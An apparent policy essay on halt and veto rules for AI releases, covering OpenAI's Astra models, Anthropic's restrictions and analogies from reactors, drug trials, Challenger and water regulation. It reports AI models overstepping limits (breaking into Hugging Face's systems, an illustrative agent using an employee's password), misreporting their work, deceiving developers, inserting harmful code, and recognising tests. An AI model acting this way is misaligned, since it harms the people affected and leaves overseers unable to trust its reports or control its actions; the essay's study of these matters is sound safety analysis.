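OpenAI slowed Astra's development soon after some of its other models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The break-in happened in the summer of 2026, while the models were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. Fortune (2026) reported that another was an unreleased model that OpenAI has not named and has since deactivated. Deactivation is a more complete halt than any in the table, but outsiders know almost nothing about the model.

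OpenAI invoked the *Preparedness Framework* when it warned about Astra's hacking ability on 7 August, although the model had no part in the break-in. It expanded its tests, moved them into isolated environments and paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, this may have been the first time a leading AI company committed to slowing one of its models because of cyber risk. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the government voluntarily, which suggests that the decision was the company's own.

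In the tests that followed, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. That score alone could not settle whether the model was Critical, because Astra might have learned about those flaws in training. OpenAI therefore built a second version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra scored 39% on this version and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%. During the test, Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate trials led by experts, it produced working attacks on a well-defended browser and a well-defended operating system. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that the model was Critical.

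By then, OpenAI had already lifted most of the halt, which it had imposed because of the Hugging Face incident and doubt about Astra. It had restarted its largest reinforcement learning run on 28 August, after introducing new safety and security requirements, and was still holding back only some smaller experimental runs. The finding, confirmed four days later, mainly affected which protections the model needed before release.

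OpenAI had to show that its safeguards covered both people misusing Astra and Astra attacking something without being asked. To test for misuse, it tried to trick the model into giving forbidden hacking help. Astra refused 91.5% of these requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The other 8.5% got past the model's refusals, so OpenAI also relied on filters, monitoring and limits on access.

To test for unprompted attacks, OpenAI built a honeypot modelled on the Hugging Face incident. A model received an extremely hard hacking task and could try to break into the surrounding security systems instead of solving it. With the usual safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break in in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. (OpenAI's launch announcement two days later gave 48% for Sol on what appears to be the same test.) OpenAI judged that the safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. It gave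 no pass mark for either test, so outsiders cannot tell whether a refusal rate of, for example, 85% would have been enough.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a limited group of organisations got it first, and paying ChatGPT users and outside developers were to follow within days. The public version can review code for security problems and repair them, but it refuses to write a sample attack that proves a flaw is real. OpenAI planned to give security professionals wider access through a programme called Daybreak. The restrictions therefore limited most customers' access to Astra's abilities without removing those abilities from the model.

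A company can withdraw a model after release only if it still controls access to it. In July 2025, OpenAI indefinitely postponed the release of a model whose weights it planned to publish, because it wanted to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas. Chief executive Sam Altman stressed that the company could not take the weights back once it had released them (OECD, *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, 2025). OpenAI published the weights in August, less than a month later.

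It is less clear who approved Astra's release. Neither *Path to Astra* nor OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which was published on the day of the release, names a decision-maker or mentions the board's Safety and Security Committee. The committee may have examined the decision, but neither document confirms that it did or that Astra needed its approval.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's behavior. It had slowed the model's predecessor, Astra, over concerns about capabilities. On 28 September 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. OpenAI confirmed this the same day and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

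Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that Astra 6.1 had scored poorly on alignment tests. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, writes that it was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions to complete a task. Ray adds that it did so without checking with the user. Kobie (2026), in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, describes the deception as failing to tell people what the model had and had not done.

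Suppose a company asks an AI agent to correct a customer's bill, but the agent lacks permission to open the record. A cautious agent would stop and ask for permission, while one with GPT-6.1's faults might find an employee's password, change the bill, and report that the job went normally. The bill would be right, but the company would not know how the agent had changed it. Each fault makes the other worse, because an honest report would at least let the company undo the damage.

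These faults also matter more in a model that works with less supervision, because people who use it to save time will check fewer of its actions. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reports that GPT-6.1 was expected to be a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially in handling tasks without human help.

#### A veto condition or a weighing of results

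Jain said OpenAI had to find the right line "between staying within scope, but also avoiding laziness", by which she meant giving up when a task becomes difficult. A model that keeps trying other approaches finishes more jobs, but it will sometimes use an approach it shouldn't. Her remark suggests that GPT-6.1 was too persistent.

That explanation fits both kinds of rule. Under weighted judgement, OpenAI would have weighed the benefits of persistence against the harm from overstepping, and a large enough improvement in persistence could have justified the release. Under a veto condition, the company would set a maximum rate of overstepping and look for the most persistent model below it. Engineers would face the same trade-off during training, but the company could not release a model above the maximum, however persistent it was.

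Some facts suggest a veto condition. OpenAI withheld the model despite its expected strengths, even though the company's annual developer event was approaching. It also withheld the model from everyone, when it could have offered it to selected customers as it had with Astra's hacking abilities. Limited access would have been a weaker remedy here because the danger came from the model's own behaviour, not its users, so even a vetted customer could have received a false report.

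But "didn't quite meet the bar" suggests a matter of degree, and Jain gave two failings as the reason. OpenAI has not published the bar or the model's scores, so outsiders cannot tell whether either failing alone would have been enough, how far the model fell short, or whether GPT-6 Astra had faced the same standard.

OpenAI's written rules don't settle the question either. Neither deception nor overstepping is a tracked category in the *Preparedness Framework*, but they could still block a release indirectly. On 1 September, OpenAI had said that a model with Astra's hacking ability must meet "a very high standard for alignment", since it could cause serious harm without a malicious user. If GPT-6.1 was also Critical in cybersecurity, which is likely for a successor to Astra, its poor alignment scores could have meant its safeguards were inadequate. The framework would then have required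 OpenAI to hold the model back. In the statements that Ray, Jackson and Kobie report, however, OpenAI gave a general bar for safety as its reason.

OpenAI's leaders most plausibly had a minimum standard for alignment, used their judgement to decide whether the model met it, and did not let good results elsewhere make up for the shortfall. The finding worked like a veto condition in this case, but it did not give anyone the power to stop a release against the leaders' wishes, because the same leaders could have decided that the model was good enough. Jackson calls the decision "seemingly unilateral", and the accounts don't mention anyone who wanted to go ahead and was prevented.

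#### How complete the stop was

Gangwar wrote that OpenAI had cancelled the model, whereas CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* suggested a delay. Both are partly right, because OpenAI abandoned this version but said it would use the same base model for future versions of GPT-6 while it worked on the failings. A company can therefore obey a strict veto on one version and still benefit from most of what it spent on training.

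The stop also applied only to the public release. Jain said OpenAI wanted development to be safe inside the company as well as for users, but the Hugging Face break-in had shown that an unreleased model can harm outsiders during testing. Jackson points out that the public must take OpenAI's word that it can continue work on this base model without another breach. Shortly before the cancellation, OpenAI had paused training of its latest models. Jackson sees the cancellation as further evidence that the company's recent pauses are serious.

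Jackson also expected some people to dismiss the decision as a bid for publicity, since calling a model too dangerous also implies that it is powerful. He thought the timing counted against this. Investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models, and some users responded to the news by promising to switch to Anthropic. Both explanations could still be partly true. Without the test results, outsiders have to judge OpenAI's sincerity by how much the decision appeared to hurt the company.

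There is generally less public evidence about cancelled models than about released ones. OpenAI published long system cards for GPT-6 Astra and its later models because it was releasing them. If companies publish test results only for models that pass, researchers can study dangerous models that a halt rule missed but cannot check whether the models it stopped were dangerous.

#### What GPT-6.2 Astra changed

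On 26 October, less than a month after the cancellation, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) presented test results for another model with the same version number, GPT-6.1 Terra. The tests covered respect for warnings, honeypots and deception of users.

OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, 50 days after it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. The card covers the cancelled model's replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, and a smaller model, GPT-6.2 Sol. Mowshowitz's commentary on the card, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports that both models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were more likely to leave out obstacles they knew about when they reported on their work.

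OpenAI evidently did not treat every decline in honest reporting as a reason to stop a release. It cancelled GPT-6.1 partly because the model's reporting was incomplete, then released GPT-6.2, which was worse than GPT-6 Astra in a closely related way. The fault may have been much milder in GPT-6.2 than in GPT-6.1, but OpenAI mainly compared GPT-6.2 with GPT-6 Astra, which does not show how much it improved on the cancelled version.

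OpenAI did respond to another adverse finding before the release. Tests showed that both models had become easier to trick into answering forbidden requests, and the company adjusted what they would refuse, which Mowshowitz considers a partial repair. A stop-until-fixed rule works the same way when the repair is quick.

The possible consequences of misalignment had grown. GPT-6.2 Astra was Critical in cybersecurity, like GPT-6 Astra, and was also the first model OpenAI released to the public that was High in AI self-improvement. It showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. Mowshowitz argues that similar alignment scores are therefore a step backwards, because the tests are less trustworthy and the model's work is more demanding. His argument is strongest for tests that a model can easily recognise.

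Early use suggested that GPT-6.2 Astra still overstepped. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz wrote that the model often did more than users had asked and that most feedback on it was negative. Altman acknowledged that OpenAI had "more work ahead" to make the new models pleasant to work with. Users' complaints are much weaker evidence than a controlled test and don't show how often the model oversteps, but they are a reason to doubt that the 50 days had fully fixed GPT-6.1's faults.

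### Anthropic's restrictions

Anthropic handled the danger of Claude Mythos, its strongest model for hacking, by refusing to release it to the public and offering it only to approved organisations, as Kobie reports. In June 2026 it released a safer version. Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with that release. On 1 September Anthropic made a similar split, launching Claude Fable 5.1 but reserving Mythos 5.1 for selected organisations, according to *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026).

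The result is the same as in the weighted judgement on Heron, the imaginary model that only vetted customers could use. It also resembles OpenAI's treatment of Astra, except that Anthropic offered the public a separate model, while OpenAI offered one model that refuses certain tasks for most users. With a separate model, attackers cannot use a trick to recover the stronger model's abilities, because they have no access to it. However, people without approval cannot use the stronger model for harmless tasks either.

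None of the four thresholds in Anthropic's current policy concerns hacking, so a veto that applied only to those thresholds would not have stopped Mythos. Anthropic restricted the model on its own judgement instead, but it can relax an unwritten restriction without breaking any published rule, and outsiders have no stated condition to check.

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that in August, Anthropic saw no need for a broader slowdown and insisted that its safety measures were strong enough for it to continue, and that OpenAI announced a few days later that it was pausing some of its work. Axios added that the disagreement could put the two companies on different release schedules while both prepared to go public.

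Anthropic had become more cautious by 30 November, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Unlike the decisions on Astra and GPT-6.1, this pause covers a group of models. Anthropic imposed it because of a weakness in the safeguards those models would share, so a good test result for one model's abilities would not be enough to end it.

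Anthropic's policy did not require the pause, and the company will judge for itself when the filters are good enough. Anyone checking that judgement would need to know which attacks the filters must block and how often they may fail. Without such a target, Anthropic could end the pause after a small improvement or continue it long after the filters were adequate.

### Findings that did not stop a model

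A review can also fail because a company bypasses it. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, Microsoft tested an early version in India without the required approval of the two companies' joint safety board. Microsoft could run the model without the board's approval, and the board had no chance to object in time. An approval rule therefore also needs a practical barrier, such as an access system that keeps the model locked until the board approves.

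OpenAI completed its review of GPT-6 Astra and released the model despite reporting that its reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The company took the decline seriously but also pointed to Astra's better scores on alignment tests. Those scores offset the decline in the release decision, even though OpenAI was relying on monitoring to catch misbehaviour that the alignment tests had missed.

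More serious evidence came after the release. On 28 September, the same day that OpenAI confirmed the cancellation of GPT-6.1, the UK's AI Security Institute published new results on GPT-6 Astra. In simulations, the model had carried out attacks that nobody had authorised, and had done so at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. Jackson quotes the institute's examples:

- it created fake identities and used them to deceive software developers;
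- it posted comments from fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews;
- it inserted harmful code into open-source software, which other people can build into their own products.

The main objection to these results is that Astra often seemed to know it was in a simulation. A model might attack an imaginary target but leave a real one alone, just as a person might steal in a video game. Robert Kirk, who leads the institute's team for testing alignment through simulated attacks, still found the behaviour concerning. He said the model's reasoning was uncertain and that it also attacked targets it had described as real.

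The institute's results are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own. Astra never attacked the forbidden systems in OpenAI's honeypot test, and OpenAI had called it its most aligned model to date. OpenAI may have improved the behaviour it knew about from the Hugging Face incident, while the institute tested different situations. Astra may also have recognised OpenAI's honeypot as a test that it would fail by attacking. In either case, a single clean result was weak evidence of how the model would behave elsewhere.

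The institute had also tested Astra before the launch, and OpenAI included an account of that work in the system card. The new results arrived 25 days after the model had passed the release gate, so they could only have triggered a halt condition. OpenAI did not withdraw Astra in response.

On the same day that OpenAI held back one model for deception and overstepping, a government body reported deception and unauthorised attacks by another model that OpenAI was already selling. This suggests that evidence has to be stronger to withdraw a model than to prevent its release, although the tests were different and don't show which model was safer. To avoid this difference, a company could decide before release which outside findings would make it restrict or withdraw a model.

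Anthropic argued in a risk report that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. In its October 2026 review of the report, METR said this was probably true, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. METR considered the report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment, and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

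METR did not find that Anthropic's models were dangerous, so its review gave the company no reason to stop under a rule that requires proof of danger. A rule that required Anthropic to rule out misalignment could have halted the models' release on the same evidence. METR's main reason for agreeing with Anthropic will weaken as the company's models become more capable.

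## What reactors, drug trials, spaceflight and water quality rules show

Engineers, doctors and environmental regulators have used veto and halt conditions for decades, and can study errors in many more cases than AI companies can. Some of their lessons apply to AI, but an AI evaluation differs from a pressure sensor or a drug trial in ways that limit the comparison.

### Sensor voting in reactors and chemical plants

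Nuclear reactors and chemical plants have automatic systems that shut them down when a reading such as pressure becomes dangerous. A faulty sensor can fail to signal that the pressure is too high, or it can signal danger when nothing is wrong. A false alarm that stops the plant is called a *spurious shutdown*.

Engineers install several sensors and set how many must raise the alarm before the plant shuts down. With "one out of two" voting, either of two sensors is enough, which is a single-veto rule. With "two out of three" voting, at least two of three sensors must raise the alarm, which is a majority rule.

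The general formula for k objections out of n applies to a single moment, but a sensor that fails silently stays broken until someone tests it, so engineers also need to account for time. Let λ be the number of hidden, dangerous faults a sensor develops per year, T the number of years between tests, s the number of false alarms per sensor per year, and r the repair time in years. *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) gives the standard approximations for rare, independent failures.

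| Voting | Chance of failing when needed | Spurious shutdowns per year |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | λT/2 | s |
| One out of two | (λT)²/3 | 2s |
| Two out of two | λT | 2s²r |
| Two out of three | (λT)² | 6s²r |

The last row shows where these formulas come from. At a time t after a test, each sensor has a chance of about λt of having a hidden fault. Two-out-of-three voting fails if any two sensors are faulty. There are three possible pairs, so the chance of this is about 3(λt)², which averages (λT)² over the interval T between tests. The three sensors together also raise 3s false alarms a year. Each false alarm leads to a shutdown if one of the other two sensors also raises one before the repair, which has a chance of 2sr, so there are 3s × 2sr = 6s²r spurious shutdowns a year.

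Suppose each sensor develops a hidden fault once every 50 years and raises a false alarm once every 10 years. Technicians test the sensors every year, and a repair takes a hundredth of a year, or about four days. One-out-of-two voting then fails 1 time in 7,500 when needed, but shuts the plant down needlessly once every 5 years. Two-out-of-three voting fails 1 time in 2,500, but shuts the plant down needlessly only once in about 1,700 years.

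These figures assume that sensors fail independently. In a *common-cause failure*, one event disables several at once, for example when a technician calibrates them all wrongly. Engineers often use beta (β) for the share of failures that affect every sensor. These failures add βλT/2 to the chance that either system fails when needed, and βs to the spurious shutdowns of systems that need more than one alarm. The table repeats the example with a beta of 5%.

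| Voting | Fails when needed: independent | Fails when needed: 5% shared | Spurious shutdown: independent | Spurious shutdown: 5% shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One out of two | 1 in 7,500 | 1 in 1,600 | Every 5 years | Every 5 years |
| Two out of three | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 1,200 | Every 1,700 years | Every 180 years |

The stricter rule is three times as safe if the sensors fail independently. If 5% of failures are shared, it is only about 1.4 times as safe and causes 36 times as many spurious shutdowns. This trade-off is the main reason many plants chose the two-out-of-three rule. The third sensor also lets technicians test or repair one sensor while the other two protect the plant.

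Spurious shutdowns are a safety problem as well as an expense. Ye warns that operators may stop trusting, and start bypassing, a system that often raises false alarms, and that every restart gives people another chance to make a mistake. Reviewers could likewise lose trust in an AI test that often blocks safe models and come to override it routinely.

Nuclear plants use two-out-of-three voting among sensors that measure the same thing. Each hazard has its own shutdown function, and any one of these can stop the plant, so a normal temperature reading cannot override a dangerous pressure reading. An AI company could copy this structure by running three separate tests for biological risk and requiring two adverse results for an adverse verdict. An adverse verdict on any one hazard would then stop the release.

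The company could not copy the calculation, however. Technicians can test a sensor by applying a known pressure, and manufacturers can collect failure rates from thousands of identical devices, but nobody has a large set of AI models known to be dangerous or safe on which to check an evaluation. AI tests may also share far more than 5% of their failures, since they often use similar questions and methods. If half of all failures in the example were shared, both voting rules would fail about 1 time in 200, half as often as a single sensor.

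### Repeated looks at a drug trial

Doctors who run a drug trial have to decide how often to look at the results before it ends. *Sequential methods and trial protocols* explains that if they never look, patients may keep receiving a treatment that the data already show to be worse. Many trials therefore have a data monitoring board, a group of independent experts who see the results during the trial. The board can recommend stopping because the drug is harmful, because it clearly works, or because the trial is unlikely to produce an answer. The organisation paying for the trial usually makes the formal decision.

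Checking a trial's results often raises the risk of a false alarm. Researchers usually accept that two treatments differ if chance alone would produce such a large difference less than 5% of the time. But the measured difference fluctuates as patients join, so a board that looks often is more likely to see it pass this test by chance. The textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis* reports that with a 5% limit at every look, the risk of a false alarm grows to 14.2% after five looks, 37.4% after 100 and 53% after 1,000. The risk after five looks is lower than the 22.6% for five independent tests because each look includes the data from earlier ones.

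The simplest correction is a stricter significance limit at each look at the data. In 1974 the statistician Klim McPherson showed that ten looks raise a 5% risk of a false positive to nearly 20%, and that a limit of 1.07% at each look brings it back to 5%. He also wanted researchers to fix the number and timing of looks in advance, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*.

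Two other corrections make it hard to stop early but keep the final test close to the usual standard. The O'Brien–Fleming boundary starts extremely strict and relaxes as data accumulate. With five equally spaced looks, the difference between the treatments at look k must be at least 2.04 × √(5/k) standard errors (a measure of how much the result varies by chance). The Haybittle–Peto boundary uses one very strict significance level, commonly 0.1%, at every look before the last.

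| Look | No correction | O'Brien–Fleming | Haybittle–Peto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.0005% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 5% | 0.13% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 5% | 0.84% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 5% | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 5% | 4.1% | 5% |
| Overall risk of a false alarm | 14.2% | 5% | At most 5.4% |

AI companies also check their models repeatedly, both at checkpoints during training and after release. If a halt condition has a small risk of a false alarm at each checkpoint, the risk of at least one false alarm over a whole training run can be large. A company that plans its checkpoints in advance could set a limit on this overall risk and divide it among the checkpoints, as drug trials do with their planned looks at the data.

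The O'Brien–Fleming boundary for stopping a drug trial early requires the strongest evidence at the start. This suits claims that a drug works, since a trial that stops too early on a lucky result can mislead doctors for years. Monitoring boards often accept weaker evidence of harm than of benefit. In an AI review, the strict early limits would make more sense for reassuring results. The review should not apply them to signs of catastrophic danger, because stopping at the start could prevent the most harm. For example, a company that has halted a model for a planned month of tests could require overwhelming evidence of safety to resume after a week.

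A drug trial also has a defined endpoint, such as the number of deaths within five years, and the drug stays the same throughout. An AI model changes between checkpoints, so test results do not accumulate as evidence about one system. After release, testers keep finding new dangers to look for, and there may be no final evaluation until the company retires the model.

*Continuous Monitoring via Repeated Significance* (2024) proposes methods for monitoring without a fixed end. One divides the allowance for false alarms into an endless series of shrinking parts. For example, a company could allow 2.5% at the first look, 1.25% at the second, and keep halving the limit, so the total never exceeds 5%. The limit at the tenth look would be only about 0.005%, and the monitoring would become less and less able to detect a new danger. For a live AI service, it may be better to accept occasional false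 alarms indefinitely and make each halt short.

### The Challenger launch

On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. A rubber ring that sealed a joint in one of the booster rockets had failed. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had recommended against launching. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reconstructed how managers reversed that recommendation that night.

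The shuttle had already passed a staged review, in which contractors certified their parts in writing and successively higher levels of NASA management approved them. Then forecasters predicted a temperature of about 26°F (−3°C) at launch. On the coldest earlier flight, the seals had been at 53°F (12°C) and a lot of soot had leaked past them. Thiokol's engineers feared that colder rubber would seal the joints too slowly. On a conference call that evening, Robert Lund, the company's vice president of engineering, recommended not launching below 53°F.

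Thiokol nearly had a veto. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said he was appalled by Thiokol's recommendation against launching but would not launch over the contractor's objection. NASA's managers challenged the evidence instead. Soot had also leaked on a flight at 75°F, and Thiokol's seal specialist, Roger Boisjoly, admitted he could not quantify the danger.

Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately, but the discussion lasted about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague kept arguing against the launch. Jerald Mason, a senior executive, then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision without polling the engineers. At about 11 p.m. they told NASA that the data were inconclusive and that Thiokol now recommended launching. The commission concluded that the managers had changed their position at NASA's urging, to accommodate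 a major customer.

The burden of proof had also shifted. Thiokol normally had to show that its boosters were ready to fly. Lund testified that on the evening before the launch, "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and his team could not. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out that such proof had been impossible to find. Five of the six joints held the next day, so anyone who had "proved" that the cold would make them all fail would have been wrong. A requirement that Thiokol rule out the danger before launch would have kept the shuttle on the ground, given the same inconclusive data.

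A written limit might have helped too. Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's booster manager, objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without it. He also objected that the rule might delay the shuttle until April. The launch director, Gene Thomas, testified that NASA would not have launched if the launch rules had included a 53°F limit. He said this with hindsight, but a limit already in the rules would at least have spared the engineers from having to justify it that night.

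But another written restriction had already failed. After an earlier flight damaged its seals, NASA imposed a launch constraint in July 1985, and Mulloy then waived it for six flights in a row. The officials who made the final launch decision did not know about the constraint, the waivers or the argument on the conference call. A manager could therefore override a safety condition without his superiors' approval or knowledge.

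AI safety reviewers can face similar pressure, because an outside evaluator may depend on the developer for access and future work, and an internal one depends on it for a salary. The developer could have reviewers record their finding before managers discuss it, require new evidence for any reversal, and send the original objection to whoever makes the final decision. These steps would make it much harder to reverse a finding unnoticed, though they would not give reviewers a veto.

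Waiting was a more useful remedy for *Challenger* than it would be for a dangerous AI model, which does not become safer by itself. Thiokol's first suggestion that day was to delay the launch until noon or the afternoon, when the air would be warmer. The engineers also had a physical explanation for the danger and a record of earlier flights. AI evaluators may see a model behave badly in a test without knowing why, or whether it would do the same elsewhere.

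*Challenger* is also famous because it ended in disaster. The six earlier flights that went ahead on waivers returned safely, and if NASA had stopped them, critics might have called the delays needless. But their safe return does not show that the risk was acceptable. Nor does the absence of an accident after an AI company overrides an adverse finding, which matters most if the company treats the good outcome as a reason to override the next one.

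### "One out, all out" in European water policy

European Union law requires countries to place each lake, river and stretch of coast in one of five classes, from high to bad. Countries measure several groups of living things, such as algae, plants, invertebrates and fish. Official guidance recommends that the group in the worst condition set the biological status, a rule known as "one out, all out". If a lake's fish and plants are in good condition but its algae are only moderate, the lake is classed as moderate and the country must restore it.

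As with AI tests, each added indicator brings another chance of a false alarm. *Combining Multiple Quality Elements and Defining Spatial Rules for WFD Classification* (Ellis, 2007) calculates this risk for a lake exactly on the border of good status, where each indicator has a 5% chance of failing the lake by accident. The chance of wrongly failing the lake is 5% with one indicator, 14.3% with three and 22.6% with five. Lakes well above the border would fail less often.

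Britain's environmental agencies considered a stricter limit for each indicator to offset this. Tony Warn of the Environment Agency objected that anyone could then keep a polluted lake from failing by adding indicators that were sure to pass, because each addition would make it harder for the bad indicator to trigger a failure. An AI company could do the same by adding easy tests to a review. Ellis saw merit in using only two or three carefully chosen indicators, keeping the 5% limit for each and accepting a total risk of 10 to 15%.

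The British rule is also less strict than its name suggests. The group Ellis advised favoured giving each lake the benefit of the doubt, and most assessments required 95% confidence that an indicator was below "good" before it could fail the lake. With few samples, assessors might never reach that confidence, even for a very polluted lake. Some members wanted to lower the requirement in such cases, but others preferred to improve the monitoring. A veto in AI review has the same problem if it requires proof that the tests are too weak to provide.

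*Integrated assessment of ecological status and misclassification of lakes* (Moe, Lyche Solheim and colleagues, 2015) compared "one out, all out" with three alternatives on ten Polish lakes. The researchers used measurements of five biological groups to simulate 10,000 new samples of each and see how often measurement error would change a lake's class.

| Rule | Main result | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
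| One out, all out | Most errors made lakes look worse than they were | More measurement error made it stricter |
| The same, without the least certain indicator | Slightly fewer errors | The missing indicator may be the one in danger |
| Average of all indicators | More errors that made lakes look better | Good results can hide damage to one group |
| Average with less weight on the least certain indicator | Fewer errors towards a worse class than under "one out, all out" | People can choose weights to get the result they want |

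Total errors did not differ significantly between the rules, so the choice of rule mainly affected which kind of mistake was more common. More measurement error led to significantly more mistakes under the two "one out, all out" rules but not under the averages. Moe and colleagues judged each rule against the class it gave for the original measurements, because nobody knew a lake's true condition. Their study shows how sensitive the rules are to measurement error, but not which rule classifies the lakes correctly. The choice matters because averaging gave nine of the ten lakes a better class.

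The indicators also need to cover different problems. *Combination of multiple biological quality elements into waterbody assessment of surface waters* (2013) found that the "one out, all out" rule gave acceptable results when the indicators responded to different kinds of pressure and measurement error was not high. Adding indicators was a particular problem when they all responded to the same pressure.

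Ellis describes a way to pool several indicators that respond to the same pressure, which can turn weak evidence into strong evidence. In one example, four indicators support a conclusion with 51%, 85%, 92% and 90% confidence. None reaches 95%, but together they give 97%. A company could use this method when several tests of one hazard are worrying but none is conclusive, provided that the tests' errors are independent. It would have to choose the method before seeing the results. Ellis warns against applying "one out, all out" first and then pooling the evidence if nothing has failed, because using both methods makes a false alarm more likely.

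Water quality regulators have advantages that AI reviewers lack. They can compare a lake with the condition they would expect without human interference, and they can sample thousands of lakes repeatedly over the years. Wrongly failing a lake may waste money on restoration, but regulators who wrongly pass one may still have time to notice the damage and repair it. An AI company has no undisturbed model for comparison and reviews only a few models a year. Wrongly passing a model could also be impossible to reverse, particularly if the company has published the weights.

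## What it costs to stop a safe model

A company has to judge from indirect evidence how often it stops safe AI models, because the public never uses the models it stops.

Testing a stopped model again comes closest to showing directly whether it was safe. OpenAI settled its doubt about Astra this way in 25 days. But a clean result is less conclusive than a bad one, because tests can miss a danger and engineers may have repaired the model in the meantime.

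A limited release shows how the model behaves in real work, including how often it refuses harmless requests. It reveals much less about misuse, because the company picks customers who are unlikely to attack anyone.

A similar model already in use can also stand in for the stopped one. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial of this kind. Novices had five hours to plan the laboratory reconstruction of a dangerous virus, with help from either Beam, then unreleased, or Kimi K3, an existing model. The trial was too small for statistical significance and involved no laboratory work. It could also only indicate whether Beam would add danger beyond Kimi K3, which might be dangerous itself. A clean record in public use does not prove a model safe, since a model with a 22% chance of causing a catastrophe each month would still have a 5% chance of going a year without one.

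### The ASL-3 decision

Claude Opus 4 may have been a false positive, and the later evidence on it is unusually good. Anthropic released the model in May 2025 under a stricter set of protections, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). These included tighter security for the model's weights and filters on requests and answers that block help with biological weapons. The decision ruled out a release under the company's ordinary safeguards but did not keep the model from the public.

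The stricter protections were for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain or make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic said in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it had not determined whether Opus 4 had this capability, but could no longer rule it out. The table gives the main biological results from Anthropic's system card for the Claude 4 models.

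| Test | Level of concern | Result for Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| People plan how to acquire a biological weapon | Up to 2.8 times the score of an internet-only group is acceptable; 5 times is a significant added risk | 2.53 times |
| Two long virology tasks for AI agents | Below 50% rules the danger out; above 80% confirms it | 83% and 72% |
| Experts look for dangerous help | No fixed limit | Substantially more risk at some steps, critical errors at others |
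| Questions about biological weapons | Better than experts on 27 of 33 | Better on 17 of 33 |
| Virology questions with images | Expert average of 22.1% | Above it, but so was the previous model |

Opus 4's ratio stayed below the 2.8 limit in the planning trial, and every participant made at least one critical error. But each group had only 8 to 10 people, and the internet-only group's average score of 25% had a margin of 13 points either way. If that average had been 22%, the ratio would have been above the limit.

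Earlier studies gave less cause for concern. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two from 2024, one with 15 teams and one with 30 experts, and neither found a significant effect. In a laboratory trial that Anthropic ran that year, described in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), the eight participants did surprisingly well with or without Claude.

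The test results were only part of the reason for the decision. After releasing its previous model, Anthropic decided to give its next, most advanced model the stronger protections even if it had not shown that the model needed them. It wanted to have the protections ready before they were necessary and to learn from using them.

#### Later evidence

The largest laboratory test of this danger began a month after the release. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models, including Opus 4, with the safety filters off. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone in a laboratory on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence.

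Four of 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) without it. People with AI did somewhat better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% without it) and generally got further through the steps of each task. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (plausible range 0.74 to 2.62).

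The trial's result suggests that Opus 4 gave novices little help in the laboratory, but it does not prove that the stricter protections were unnecessary. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. So few finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It also did not test obtaining materials or setting up a laboratory. Participants could switch between several companies' models, so the result does not isolate the effect of Opus 4.

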